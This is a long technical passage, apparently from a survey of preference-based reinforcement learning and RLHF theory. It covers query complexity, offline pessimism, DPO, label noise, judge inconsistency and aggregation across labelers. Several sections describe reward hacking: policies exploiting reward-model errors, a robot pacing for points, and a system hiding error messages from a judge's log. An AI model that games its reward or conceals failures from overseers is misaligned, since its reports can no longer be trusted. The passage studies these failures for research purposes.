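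In a small problem with S states, A actions and H steps per episode, the algorithm UCBVI-BF needs about H³SA/ε² episodes to come within ε of the best policy. With the interface, it needs the same number of episodes, plus about H²S²A²/(α²ε²) comparisons between single actions in given states. With 20 states, five actions, ten steps and τ = 1, this is roughly 260 comparisons per episode, ignoring constants and logarithms. The theorem therefore shows that learning from preferences requires no additional interaction with the environment, but it can still require a lot of human work. The interface's advantage is that the number of queries depends on how complicated the reward is, not on how hard the environment is to explore.

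The interface assumes that one of the initial candidates is the true reward function. It also assumes that the link function is known and has a positive slope everywhere, for the reasons shown in the earlier examples from the same paper. Finally, the judge must be available during training and make independent errors each time a question comes up.

Wang and colleagues also give a variant, P-OMLE, that asks each question only once and fits the reward by maximum likelihood, as RLHF does. In one class of problems, its query count grows in proportion to d instead of d³, but the count also depends on how hard the environment is to learn. Under the Plackett–Luce model, a judge could answer many repetitions of a question at once by ranking several copies of the same two trajectories. The researchers doubt this would work with people, who are unlikely to rank the copies independently.

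Standard RLHF instead fits the reward model once, before the policy starts to change. This requires fewer interruptions, but the comparisons must already include the kinds of output a good policy will produce. Wang and colleagues point out that, without a good existing dataset, finding such outputs in advance is at least as hard as the reinforcement learning problem itself. Their interface avoids this problem because the judge answers questions about new trajectories that the learning algorithm finds as it improves.

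### What a fixed dataset can guarantee

With a fixed dataset, a rarely compared output can look best by luck. Suppose A's true reward is 1 higher than B's, and C's is 1 lower than B's. Labelers compare A with B 1,000 times but C with B only once. C has a 27% chance of winning that comparison. If it wins, the maximum-likelihood estimate puts C infinitely far above B, and a policy that maximises the estimated reward always outputs C, whose true reward is 2 lower than A's. The expected loss is 0.54, and more comparisons of A with B don't reduce it.

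Zhu and colleagues prove a general version of this failure. In their example with four actions, the policy that maximises the fitted reward has an expected shortfall of at least 0.1 for any number of comparisons n above one. A cautious policy trained on the same data has a shortfall that shrinks at a rate of 1/√n. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains that the same failure occurs with ordinary rewards, so the problem comes from the fixed dataset rather than the use of rankings.

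The cautious method, called pessimism, evaluates each policy under the worst reward function that still fits the data well. In the example, suppose C won its comparison and the developer keeps every reward function whose log-likelihood is within 2 of the highest. A could then be as little as about 0.86 above B, while C could be as much as 1.86 below B, so the cautious policy chooses A. If C were the best output, the policy would miss it, but it would still do at least as well as the well-tested alternative.

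Caution also changes what the dataset must contain. If a policy simply trusts the estimates, every output needs enough comparisons, since any poorly measured one might come out on top. A cautious policy needs good coverage only of the outputs that a good policy would give, because uncertainty about bad outputs merely makes them less attractive. The bound of Zhu and colleagues has the form

shortfall ≤ constant × (Λ/γ) × √(d/n),

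ignoring smaller terms. The coverage term Λ is small when the comparisons measure the difference between the good outputs and a reference point precisely, and γ is the smallest slope of the logistic curve. The bound needs a reference point because comparisons never measure an output's reward on its own. No method can improve on the dependence on Λ, d and n by more than a constant factor.

In *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023) extend the guarantee to general classes of reward function, including neural networks. If the reference point is the average reward of the dataset's outputs, then with high probability their policy is at least as good as that average. Finding the policy exactly is computationally hard in general, so they also describe an approximate version that adds the data-fitting requirement to the objective as a penalty.

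In practice, the KL penalty provides some caution, and Zhu and colleagues regard their analysis as a justification for it. But the KL penalty discourages outputs that the starting model rarely produces, whereas pessimism discourages outputs that the comparisons provide little information about. The two roughly coincide only if labelers compared typical outputs of the starting model, and then neither helps the policy much with outputs far better than those. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) concludes that the coverage term probably becomes enormous in realistic settings, so it recommends collecting new comparisons during training.

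### Comparing scores with preferences directly

A preference between complete trajectories gives an order instead of a number, and a single judgement instead of a reward for each step. Ren and Xie (2026) separate these two effects in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* They consider trajectories of H steps, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, and a fixed dataset that covers the best policy's actions well.

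| Feedback | Trajectories or pairs needed to come within ε of the best policy |
|---|---|
| A reward after every step | At least of order H³/ε² |
| One noisy total for each trajectory | Of order H⁴/ε² |
| One preference for each pair of trajectories | Of order H⁴/ε², multiplied by constants of the preference model |

Losing the individual rewards introduces an extra factor of H, and Ren and Xie prove that no method based on totals can avoid it. Replacing the totals with preferences doesn't change the power of H in the leading term. Their algorithm still estimates rewards for the individual steps, and the only change is that a logistic loss replaces the squared error between predicted and observed totals.

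The constants depend on the preference model over the whole range of totals, from 0 to H. If τ stays fixed as trajectories get longer, the constants may include a factor that grows exponentially with the largest gap. The comparison is fairest when τ grows with H, so that judges still make mistakes on the largest gaps.

Ren and Xie's results appear to contradict a theorem by Zhan and colleagues that covering each good action separately is not enough for learning from trajectory preferences. But the two papers make different assumptions about the data. Ren and Xie draw both trajectories in each pair from the same policy, which chooses every action from the current state alone, while Zhan and colleagues allow the trajectories to come from two different distributions.

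A two-step example shows why it matters how trajectories are generated. Suppose a system can press a button at each step, and in the data it presses at both steps in half the trajectories and at neither in the rest. Comparisons can establish that the two presses together are worth 0.5, but not whether the first is worth 1 and the second −0.5, or the reverse. The best policy presses only at the step worth 1, which can't be identified from the data. Every action has good coverage, but the best trajectory never appears. Covering whole trajectories can be much harder than covering individual actions. If the best policy takes each of ten actions twice as often as the policy that generated the data, its complete trajectory can be 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times rarer in the data.

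Scores for whole trajectories can also be very hard to learn from. Ren and Xie consider tasks that succeed only if every step succeeds, with a label of 1 for success and 0 for failure. In the worst case, the number of trajectories any method needs doubles with each additional step. By their bound, a task with 30 steps takes more than 268 million trajectories to bring the expected shortfall below 1/8. Since these labels are numbers rather than rankings, the difficulty comes from judging only the final result.

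### Training hard against an estimated score

A reward model with small average errors can still be a poor guide for optimisation, because optimisation favours outputs with high scores and some of those scores are too high by mistake. The simplest example is best-of-N sampling, which generates N outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose that true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and that the reward model adds independent errors of the same size. The highest-scoring of 100 outputs has an average score 3.5 above the mean, but half of that gain is error, so its true reward averages only 1.8 above the mean.

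In this example, the true reward still rises with N. It can fall when the reward model makes rare but large mistakes. Suppose the model scores ordinary answers correctly, but one answer in 1,000 is of an odd kind that it scores at 10 when the true reward is −3.

| Outputs to choose from | Chance that at least one is odd | Average true reward of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.0 |
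| 1,000 | 63% | −0.7 |

Researchers call this decline over-optimisation, or reward hacking when the policy has learned to exploit the errors. In 2023 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured it using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained other reward models on its preferences and optimised against those. The gold reward first rose in proportion to √K, where K is the KL divergence from the starting model, and later fell. They also varied the number of comparisons but found no simple law for its effect.

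Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their theoretical model, the rewards of different outputs are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and each output is a suitable answer to a randomly chosen prompt with probability p. After n comparisons, a policy with a KL divergence of at most K can improve the average reward by at most

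σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pn)}).

Both limits follow from the fact that the best of N draws from a normal distribution lies about σ√(2 log N) above the mean. Choosing the best of N outputs uses a KL divergence of about log N, so a KL limit of K allows a choice among roughly e^K outputs. The other limit comes from the data, since n comparisons involve at most 2n outputs, of which about 2pn suit a given prompt, and the developer knows nothing about the rest.

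Adding data therefore helps slowly. If p is 1%, increasing the dataset from 10,000 to a million comparisons raises the data limit from 3.3σ to 4.5σ. The formula also indicates how far to train. K should grow in step with log(pn), so doubling the dataset justifies raising K by only about 0.7. Beyond that, the comparisons provide little reliable information for training.

The proof of this limit doesn't depend on the labels being comparisons, so the limit would hold even if the developer knew the exact rewards of all 2n outputs. Aouad and colleagues also show that, with p fixed and n and K large, suitable comparisons achieve at least about 71% of the limit. In this model, then, scores have only a modest advantage over rankings. This is partly because the rewards have the same spread on every prompt, which removes the differences in stakes that make reward sizes important.

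To test the law, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. They generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and used the trained models to select among them. With exact labels and the smallest model, a curve in √(log n) explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold reward. A curve in log n did almost as well, at 99.0%, while √n explained only 80.3%. For the two larger models, √(log n) fitted significantly better than log n. The results were similar when the researchers replaced best-of-N, which uses only the order of the scores, with the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which also uses their sizes.

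They repeated the experiment with labels drawn from the Bradley–Terry model, which changed 33.6% of the exact labels. The same law fitted a little less well, explaining about 95–96% of the variation. For the smallest model, log n now fitted slightly better than √(log n). In the theory, such noise lowers the achievable gain by a constant factor but does not change the law's form.

These experiments measure how good the result could be with ideal stopping, because the researchers used the gold reward to find the best N for each reward model. A developer has no gold reward. The researchers also enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, keeping 300 comparisons per prompt, so the results don't show the effect of more comparisons on the same prompts. They reranked existing answers and did not train a policy. A trained policy might find kinds of output that the starting model almost never produces.

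Label errors in real datasets may be less orderly. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that the share of wrong labels in public preference datasets ranges from very small to nearly 50%, which would make the labels almost useless. It also argues that errors are more common on complex or ambiguous prompts, and that reward models memorise some of these errors, which the policy can then exploit.

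Labelling errors distort the sizes of the gaps between scores even when every pair is equally likely to be mislabelled. If 20% of labels are flipped at random, a true gap of 1 produces a win rate of 64% and a fitted gap of 0.57, while a true gap of 3 produces a win rate of 77% and a fitted gap of 1.22. The order is preserved, but the second gap is about twice the first instead of three times.

### Direct preference optimisation

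Some methods skip the separate reward model. The best known is DPO, which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. It starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, π* = π₀ exp(r/λ)/Z. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = λ log[π*(y | x)/π₀(y | x)] + λ log Z(x).

The last term is the same for every output to a given prompt, so it cancels when two outputs are compared. DPO puts the remaining term into the logistic loss and minimises

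−Σ log σ(λ log[π(y_w | x)/π₀(y_w | x)] − λ log[π(y_l | x)/π₀(y_l | x)]).

The policy acts as its own reward model. The unknown zero point of each prompt disappears along with Z(x), but the assumption about the link function remains, and the sizes still come from pooling single answers. These sizes strongly affect the policy. If the estimated value of a citation is 1 and λ is 0.1, DPO raises the odds of the cited answer relative to the uncited one by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. An error of 0.5 in the estimated value multiplies or divides that factor by about 150.

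*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compares DPO with two-stage RLHF. With unlimited data from a Bradley–Terry judge, both methods find the best policy if the reward model can represent the true reward and the policy model can represent the best policy. If only the policy model is too limited, RLHF still finds the best policy that model can represent, while DPO may not. If only the reward model is too limited, DPO does better. When both are too limited, either method can do better, and DPO that collects new comparisons during training can outperform both standard methods.

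A separate reward model can work better when data is limited, because the reward may be simpler than the policy. To choose each word well, a policy has to account for how the starting model is likely to continue the text, while a reward model only has to score the finished answer. Shi and colleagues construct a task with two-word outputs in which only k of d features affect the reward of the first word. If the reward model is trained to exploit this simplicity, its estimation error is at most about √(k log d/n), where n is the number of comparisons, while DPO's error is at least of order d/n. The advantage holds only for small datasets, because d/n shrinks faster as n grows. With d = 1,000 and k = 5, the two expressions are equal at about 29,000 comparisons, ignoring constants. In experiments with a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model and 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, separate reward models were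 more accurate than DPO's implicit ones, especially on the smaller datasets.

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, reach a related conclusion for simpler models. In their bounds, the statistical error is of order √(d_R/n) for RLHF and d_P/(λn) for DPO, where d_R and d_P are the numbers of reward and policy parameters. Reducing λ makes DPO more sensitive to noise in the data, while increasing it keeps the policy closer to the starting model. If the reward model can't represent the true reward, RLHF has an additional error that more data don't remove. DPO has a corresponding error, but a developer can control it by adjusting λ. Both methods depend on how well the dataset covers good outputs.

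### Policy gradients without a reward model

DPO's formula applies when the policy's choices fully determine the outcome, as when a language model writes an answer, but not when actions have random effects, as a robot's can. *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (Zhang and Ying, 2024) proposes a method that handles random effects. In each round, the algorithm changes the policy's parameters slightly in a random direction and produces trajectories with both the old and the new policy. Several judges compare each pair of trajectories, and the algorithm converts their win rate into a reward gap through the link function. The average gap estimates how much the change improved the policy, and combining many of these estimates gives an approximate gradient.

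Zhang and Ying's method needs only comparisons of individual trajectories, whereas the ranking method of Tang and colleagues assumes a judge who can rank policies by their true average reward without error. Because Zhang and Ying convert each pair's win rate before averaging, large gains and losses keep their proper weight. However, their method requires many judgements. One term in its error bound is of order d²√(log M/M), where M is the number of judgements per pair and d the number of policy parameters. Even for 100 parameters, reducing this term to 0.1 would take more than ten billion judgements per pair, ignoring constants. The bound may be pessimistic, and the method did better than DPO and PPO in simulations with random environments, but it is far from practical for a language model with billions of parameters.

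Leaving out the reward model removes one possible source of error, but researchers still need to know how a judge's mistakes depend on the difference in quality between the two responses.

| Method | Link function | What the model must represent | Repeated answers to the same question | Judge needed during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model fitted once | Known | The true reward | No | No |
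| Preference-to-reward interface | Known | The true reward | Yes | Yes |
| DPO | Known, usually logistic | The best policy under the KL penalty | No | No |
| Zhang and Ying's policy gradient | Known, not necessarily logistic | No reward function | Yes | Yes |

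## What the guarantees assume about a single judge

The guarantees hold for people only to the extent that people behave like the oracle assumed in the proofs. The table lists what the main results require of that oracle.

| Result | Errors allowed | Link function | Independent errors | Latent utility | True reward among the candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZO-RankSGD | None | Not used | Not relevant | Fixed | Not needed |
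| Accelerated method with majority votes | Right with probability of at least p, above one half | Not used | Needed | Fixed | Not needed |
| Comparison gradient | Depend on the gap | Unknown, but with the same positive slope at zero on every prompt | Needed | Fixed | Not needed |
| Preference-to-reward interface | Depend on the gap | Known, with a minimum slope | Needed | Fixed | Needed |
| Cautious policy from a fixed dataset | Depend on the gap | Logistic, with a minimum slope | Needed | Fixed | Needed |
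| Zhang and Ying's policy gradient | Depend on the gap | Known | Needed | Fixed | Not needed |
| Online learning from recent rankings | Depend on the gap | Plackett–Luce with known τ | Needed | May drift slowly | Not needed |

All seven results also take for granted that the judge compares outputs by the reward the developer wants to raise.

### The shape of the errors

Methods that turn win rates into reward gaps rely on the link function, the curve that relates the two. If the curve is wrong, the estimated gaps will be the wrong size however much data there is. In principle, three outputs are enough to test the curve. Suppose A beats B and B beats C, each 73% of the time. The logistic curve then predicts that A beats C about 88% of the time, and the cumulative normal curve predicts about 89%. Even if the first two rates were known exactly, it would take about 10,000 comparisons of A with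 C to tell the two curves apart reliably. RLHF datasets have only one or a few judgements per pair, so they cannot support this test.

Researchers can still check whether a single score per option predicts new comparisons. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) fits Bradley–Terry scores to part of a set of language model comparisons, then tests how well they predict the rest compared with raw win rates. After a filtering step, the scores predicted no worse than the win rates. The filtering also reduced the number of warnings of a poor fit, so the result partly reflects which data remained. This kind of test supports using one score per option, but it provides little evidence for the exact curve relating score differences to win probabilities, since a model with normally distributed errors would probably pass too.

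Whitfill and Slocum conclude that the Bradley–Terry assumption of a logistic curve fails. When labelers stated in money how much better one response was than another, the amounts were more tightly bunched around the centre than a logistic distribution and had thinner tails. But these data show how stated gaps vary across pairs of responses. The Bradley–Terry model describes how a judge's answers vary when the judge sees the same pair repeatedly, and it allows any distribution of gaps across pairs.

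Their conceptual objection is stronger. Almost everyone would prefer an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and accurate health advice to dangerously wrong advice. Both win rates are close to 100% because both differences are easy to notice, so the model treats the differences as about equally large even though the second matters much more.

The distortion can also reverse the order of importance. Suppose a spelling mistake lowers an answer's value by 0.1 and a wrong dose lowers it by 10. Labelers favour the corrected spelling 95% of the time, but those without medical training favour the right dose only 60% of the time. With τ = 1, the fitted gaps are 2.9 for the spelling mistake and 0.4 for the dose. The example also violates a condition of Chen and colleagues' theorem, which requires the slope at zero to be the same on every prompt.

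Careless answers compress large gaps most, as randomly flipped labels do. If just 2% of answers are random, true gaps of 6τ and 10τ are fitted as 4.4τ and 4.6τ. Some carelessness is normal in annotation. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how people want chatbots to use remembered information, discarded 151 of 972 judgements because of incomplete response pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour.

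Labelling errors can shrink the gaps between a reward model's scores long before they disturb the order. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, randomly reversed some of the labels in a public dataset of comparisons and trained reward models on the result. Reversing about 16% of the labels halved the average gap in an 86-million-parameter model, while the same effect took about 33% in a 2-billion-parameter model. Yet with 10% reversed, accuracy on pairs fell by only 0.9 percentage points. Developers who monitor only accuracy would miss most of the damage to the gaps.

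Wu also reversed 30% of the labels, selecting pairs by the size of their gaps. Reversing the labels on the pairs with the smallest gaps changed the smaller model's preference on 40% of pairs, compared with 23% when the pairs with the largest gaps were reversed. Randomly reversing half of all labels, which destroys all the information in them, changed 44%. Reversing every label on the close pairs is a harsher test than ordinary hesitation, because a judge who cannot decide is wrong only about half the time. The result is more relevant to a bias that consistently favours the worse of two similar answers.

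### Asking the same person again

Chen and colleagues define the oracle so that each call draws a new random error. Majority voting and every method that estimates a win rate by repeating a question depend on this. But a person asked the same question twice may remember their first answer or misread the same sentence again.

Suppose that any two answers to the same question have a correlation of ρ. Then n answers measure the win rate only as precisely as

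n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent ones, which never exceeds 1/ρ. In the earlier example of majority voting, a judge who was right 90% of the time had to answer each question 51 times. With ρ = 0.2, those 51 answers are worth fewer than five. A person who always repeats the first answer has a correlation of 1 and adds nothing after it. The method of Chayti and colleagues, which repeats a question until the answer changes, would never stop.

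Longer rankings don't avoid the problem. Wang and colleagues suggest that a judge could rank several copies of the same two outputs. This relies on the Plackett–Luce model, in which the results for pairs with no output in common are independent. Most people would notice that the copies were identical and group them together, so ranking three copies of each output would give the same answer three times.

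RLHF usually collects one judgement on each of many pairs, which is safer than asking about the same pair repeatedly. If a labeler misreads one answer, the mistake affects one pair, and a reward model that pools thousands of pairs can average it out. Pooling doesn't help when the same mistake recurs across pairs. If a labeler always mistakes a confident tone for accuracy, for example, the reward model learns to reward that tone.

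In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people judged the same pairs again after three days. They preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons.

| First judgement | Same response preferred again | Share | Implied chance of picking the favoured response | Implied gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | 85% | 1.7τ |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | 71% | 0.9τ |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | 80% | 1.4τ |

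The last two columns assume independent errors, Bradley–Terry choices and equal gaps within each row. People were more consistent when they had stated a stronger preference, as the theory predicts, but the difference could be chance with so few comparisons. The figures also don't measure how often people were right, because someone who makes the same mistake both times counts as consistent. Recurring errors would therefore make the judges look more accurate than they are.

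The order in which outputs appear is one possible source of recurring errors. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) tested four language models as judges, each on 1,200 pairs shown in both orders. When a model had to choose, it reversed its verdict by picking the same position both times in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the model. An unbiased judge who answered at random would do this half the time, so the rate mixes bias with inconsistency. The researchers still found a clear position bias, and asking again in the same order would reproduce it.

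These results may not apply to people. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of two responses on a five-point scale and later rated some pairs again in reverse order. No repeated rating differed from the original by more than one point. But the annotators rated similarity, not preference, and on a five-point preference scale a one-point change can turn a slight preference into a tie.

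Showing outputs in random order removes the advantage of either position, but it also changes the link function. If the first position adds 2τ to an output's perceived utility, two equal outputs still each win half the time, averaged over both orders. But an output that is better by 1τ wins only 61% of the time instead of 73%, from which the logistic formula gives a gap of 0.45τ. The slope at zero falls to 42% of what it was. A method that needs only a positive, constant slope still works, but one that inverts the logistic curve underestimates the gap. If position matters more on some prompts than on others, both methods give the wrong weights.

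In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question whether inconsistency always reflects a weak preference. They accept that interpretation when people weigh real considerations differently from one occasion to the next. But a 50% win rate can also come from a judge who has no opinion and answers only because the task requires it. The Bradley–Terry model treats both cases as a tie. Survey researchers have studied such answers since 1964, when Philip Converse found that people's answers to some political questions had little relation to their earlier ones.

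In two datasets of human feedback, Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistent answers were skewed in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent annotators moved average ratings by 13 points on a 100-point scale and, for 18.6% of prompts, reversed the majority's judgement of whether content was harmful. The content was contested, and the researchers expect preferences to be more stable when one output is clearly better than another.

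### Differences too small to see

Optimisation from exact comparisons works best when the compared points are close together, because curvature then reverses fewer comparisons. Tang and colleagues say that perturbations should be small, but large enough in practice for people to tell the outputs apart. In their image experiment, moderate changes to the noise produced similar but visibly different pictures. They used only deterministic samplers, so any difference between two pictures came from the change in the noise.

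Their theorem makes the perturbation h shrink in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds. A hundred times as many rounds therefore requires perturbations ten times smaller. Suppose that a judge cannot see any difference in f below some threshold θ. Two trial points differ by roughly h‖∇f‖, so h must be at least about θ/‖∇f‖. By Tang and colleagues' bound, progress also requires h to be below ‖∇f‖/(C_d L). Both conditions can hold only if

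‖∇f‖ ≥ √(C_d L θ),

ignoring constant factors. Below that slope, the guarantee no longer promises progress, however many questions the judge answers. On a round bowl with curvature L, the remaining error is then about C_d θ/2, so the precision of the final result depends on the judge's eyesight rather than on the number of rounds.

A threshold does even more damage to the comparison gradient, which relies on a positive slope at zero. With a threshold, the win rate is exactly one half for all small steps, so the comparison gradient is zero everywhere. Larger steps make differences visible but bring back the saturation that small steps are meant to avoid.

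Tang and colleagues also tested their algorithm with noisy rankings and found that it still worked well, but they left the theory for future research. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* instead tested models only on pairs where one response was much better, because judgements on the remaining pairs were too inconsistent. Excluding those pairs makes the labels more reliable but removes the close comparisons that small-step methods need.

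Making differences larger also has limits. Wang and colleagues let the judge compare only trajectories that the system has produced. An algorithm could construct more informative ones, but people may be unable to judge material as unfamiliar as random pixels.

### What the judge compares

In theory, a judge who watches two clips of a robot adds up the rewards in each and compares the totals. In 2022 W. Bradley Knox and colleagues proposed that people instead judge how far each clip departs from the best possible behaviour. They call this departure regret. In an environment without randomness, the regret of a clip is

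V*(start) − [total reward in the clip + V*(end)],

where V* is the reward that the best policy would collect from a given state onwards.

Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step until it reaches a door five steps away. In one clip it takes two steps towards the door, and in another it takes two steps away. The total reward is −2 in both clips, so a judge who compares totals has no preference. The first clip has a regret of zero, because the robot wasted no steps. The second has a regret of 4, because the robot wasted two steps and needs two more to get back. Most people would probably prefer the first clip.

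Knox and colleagues collected preferences between short clips from a grid-world game and found that regret predicted people's choices better than total reward did. If people judge this way, a reward model that assumes they compare total reward learns the wrong quantity. In the example, it would score each step towards the door 0 and each step away −2. Adding the same constant to every step's score also doesn't change comparisons between clips of equal length, so those comparisons can't determine the constant. If the fitted scores are 1.5 higher at every step, a step towards the door earns 1.5 and a step away loses 0.5. The robot can then collect points forever by pacing back and forth without reaching the door.

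A judge who compares regret can also provide information that a judge of outcomes cannot. In Wang and colleagues' impossibility example, exact comparisons of the resulting states could not show whether the safe or the risky action was better. A judge who knew the correct probabilities and assessed the decision itself would prefer the action with the higher average reward, but this removes the difficulty only because such a judge already knows which action is best.

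The two theories give the same result for complete answers to a single prompt. Both answers start from the same prompt and nothing follows them, so the difference in regret equals the difference in reward. The distinction matters for clips of robots, unfinished answers and systems that take many steps with uncertain results.

Judges may also see only part of what happened. In 2024 Leon Lang and colleagues studied judges who fill the gaps with their own beliefs and then compare expected reward. In one of their examples, a system installs software and can hide error messages from the log. Suppose a successful installation is worth 1 and a failed one 0, and the judge assumes a 90% chance of success when no errors appear. The judge then values a hidden failure at 0.9 and a visible one at 0. A reward model trained on these judgements will score hiding errors almost as highly as avoiding them.

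More comparisons would only confirm this lesson, since the judge makes no random errors and applies the same belief each time. Lang and colleagues show that modelling what the judge saw and believed can sometimes recover the true reward. In other cases, several reward functions fit all the judge's answers, so no amount of data can separate them.

Even a fully informed judge may reward something that the developer's candidate reward functions cannot express. Suppose the judge in the earlier cups-and-plates example also objects to plates stacked on cups, and none of the candidates in the preference-to-reward interface accounts for this. Once the interface has learned the value of one cup and of one plate, the remaining candidates all assign the same value to a stack, so the interface returns the wrong reward without consulting the judge. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that the true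 reward is one of the candidates.

### Preferences that change over time

Most of these methods also need the latent utility to stay the same while the judge answers. Wu tested how firmly people hold on to a choice. Fifty participants picked the better of two AI responses, then explained their choice on a page that sometimes showed the rejected response in its place. They failed to notice the substitution in 91% of 200 trials, and 39 of the 50 missed all four they were shown. The page showed neither the other response nor its label, so participants had to rely on memory. The experiment doesn't show that their original choices were arbitrary, but it does suggest that asking people to explain a choice is a poor way to check it.

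The retest after three days also doesn't show whether preferences changed. A judge with a fixed utility and random errors would agree with their earlier answers as often after three days as after three minutes. Only a decline in agreement over longer intervals would indicate a change.

Liu and colleagues analyse the case where utilities change between rounds. As in their result on consistent judges, an agent chooses among several actions in each of T rounds, but the ranking it receives now reflects only that round's utilities. Its regret, in the online-learning sense, is how much less it earns in total than it would have earned by always choosing the best single action. If regret grows linearly with T, the average loss per round does not shrink to zero.

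Their Theorem 5.1 shows that, at any temperature up to 0.1, for every algorithm there is a sequence of utilities that causes linear growth. The proof uses two actions and τ = 0.1. Action b always has utility 0, while the utility of action a changes at random from round to round in one of two ways.

| | Utility of a | Average utility of a | How often a ranks first | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
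| Sequence 1 | 0.15 in 69% of rounds, −0.5 in 31% | −0.05 | 56.8% | b |
| Sequence 2 | 0.1 in 42% of rounds, −0.02 in 58% | 0.03 | 56.8% | a |

The rankings follow the same distribution in both sequences, so no algorithm can learn which one it faces. An algorithm that chooses *a* in a fraction q of the rounds loses an average of 0.05q per round in sequence 1 and 0.03(1 − q) in sequence 2. The best compromise is q = 3/8, where it still loses about 0.019 per round in either sequence. The temperature of 0.1 isn't a sharp limit, because doubling every utility in the example gives the same win rates at τ = 0.2.

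The cause is the same as when a developer averages win rates over prompts with large gaps. In sequence 1, action a's occasional large losses count for too little because the judge's answers are already almost certain. A developer could normally correct this by repeating each question and converting each win rate separately, but here the utility changes before the judge can answer again.

Learning becomes possible if utilities drift slowly. Let P be the total change in utilities over all T rounds. Liu and colleagues assume that P grows more slowly than T, so that the average change per round, P/T, approaches zero. Their algorithm passes its estimates from the last m rankings to a standard learning algorithm. A longer window reduces the random error of order 1/√m but includes older preferences, which adds an error of up to about mP/T. The two balance when m is about (T/P)^(2/3), and the added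 loss per round is then of order

(P/T)^(1/3),

ignoring logarithms. Halving it requires drift eight times slower. If the judge ranks only the actions that the agent proposes, the exponent in their bound falls to 1/5, and halving the loss requires drift 32 times slower.

Liu and colleagues also tested ranking feedback in a simulated service that has to learn which of four language models (Qwen3-32B, Phi-4, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B) best answers a user's prompts. A reward model scored the four models' answers to randomly drawn prompts, and the algorithm received rankings based on each model's average score so far. The average regret fell over time, so the service performed nearly as well as the best single model. The method worked even though the scores jumped from prompt to prompt, whereas its theorem assumes that they drift slowly.

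The simulation did not test a user whose tastes change, because every prompt came from the same dataset and the same reward model scored every answer. It also used rankings of average scores, which are easier to learn from than rankings of scores at a given moment. Liu and colleagues chose among windows of 50,000 to 150,000 rankings in their other simulations, which ran for ten million rounds. A person ranking one set of options a minute, eight hours a day, would need more than 100 days to fill the shortest window, and the method works only if that person's preferences hardly change during that time.

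## Judges who disagree, and preferences that run in circles

Labelers disagree partly because some are careless and partly because they want different things from an answer. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) points out that the usual fitting method treats disagreements as noisy readings of one common truth. If people disagree because their values differ, there is no common truth to recover, and fitting a reward model is more like counting votes.

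### What one reward model learns from two groups

Suppose utilities range from 0 to 1 and every user follows the Bradley–Terry model with τ = 0.2, so 1/τ = 5. Most users slightly prefer answer A, while a minority strongly prefers answer B.

| | Share of users | Utility of A | Utility of B | How often they choose A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 85% | 0.1 | 0 | 62% |
| Minority | 15% | 0 | 1 | 0.7% |
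| Everyone (average) | 100% | 0.085 | 0.15 | 53% |

If each user answers once, a reward model trained on the answers gives A the higher score. RLHF then moves the policy towards A, although B's average utility is about 1.8 times as high. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) say that the reward model represents a "mythical user". Here the mythical user prefers A by 0.024, a margin that no user in the population has.

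If everybody preferred A by 0.024, they would also choose A 53% of the time, and A would be the right choice. Collecting more answers cannot distinguish the two populations. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* notes that this ambiguity arises under any link function that isn't a straight line. As with averages over prompts, the curve flattens at large gaps, so the minority's gap, which is ten times the majority's, moves the win rate only four times as far from one half.

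### Why the scores follow the Borda count

With more than two answers, the result also depends on which answers the labelers see. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), by Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, proves that a reward model fitted to a mixed population ranks answers by their Borda count. This score, used in voting, is how often an answer beats a random answer from the set that labelers compare.

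The proof assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can give each output any score. At the lowest loss, a tiny change to one score leaves the loss unchanged, which for output y means that

Σ D(z) σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ D(z) P(y ≻ z).

Here D(z) is the frequency of output z in the comparisons, and P(y ≻ z) is the share of the population's answers that favour y over z. The right side is the Borda count of y. The left side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every output, so an output with a higher Borda count always has a higher score.

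This makes the scores sensitive to near-copies. Suppose users report their preferences without error, and 60% prefer A to B and 40% prefer B to A. The developer then adds C, a paraphrase of B that everyone ranks just below B.

| Output | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
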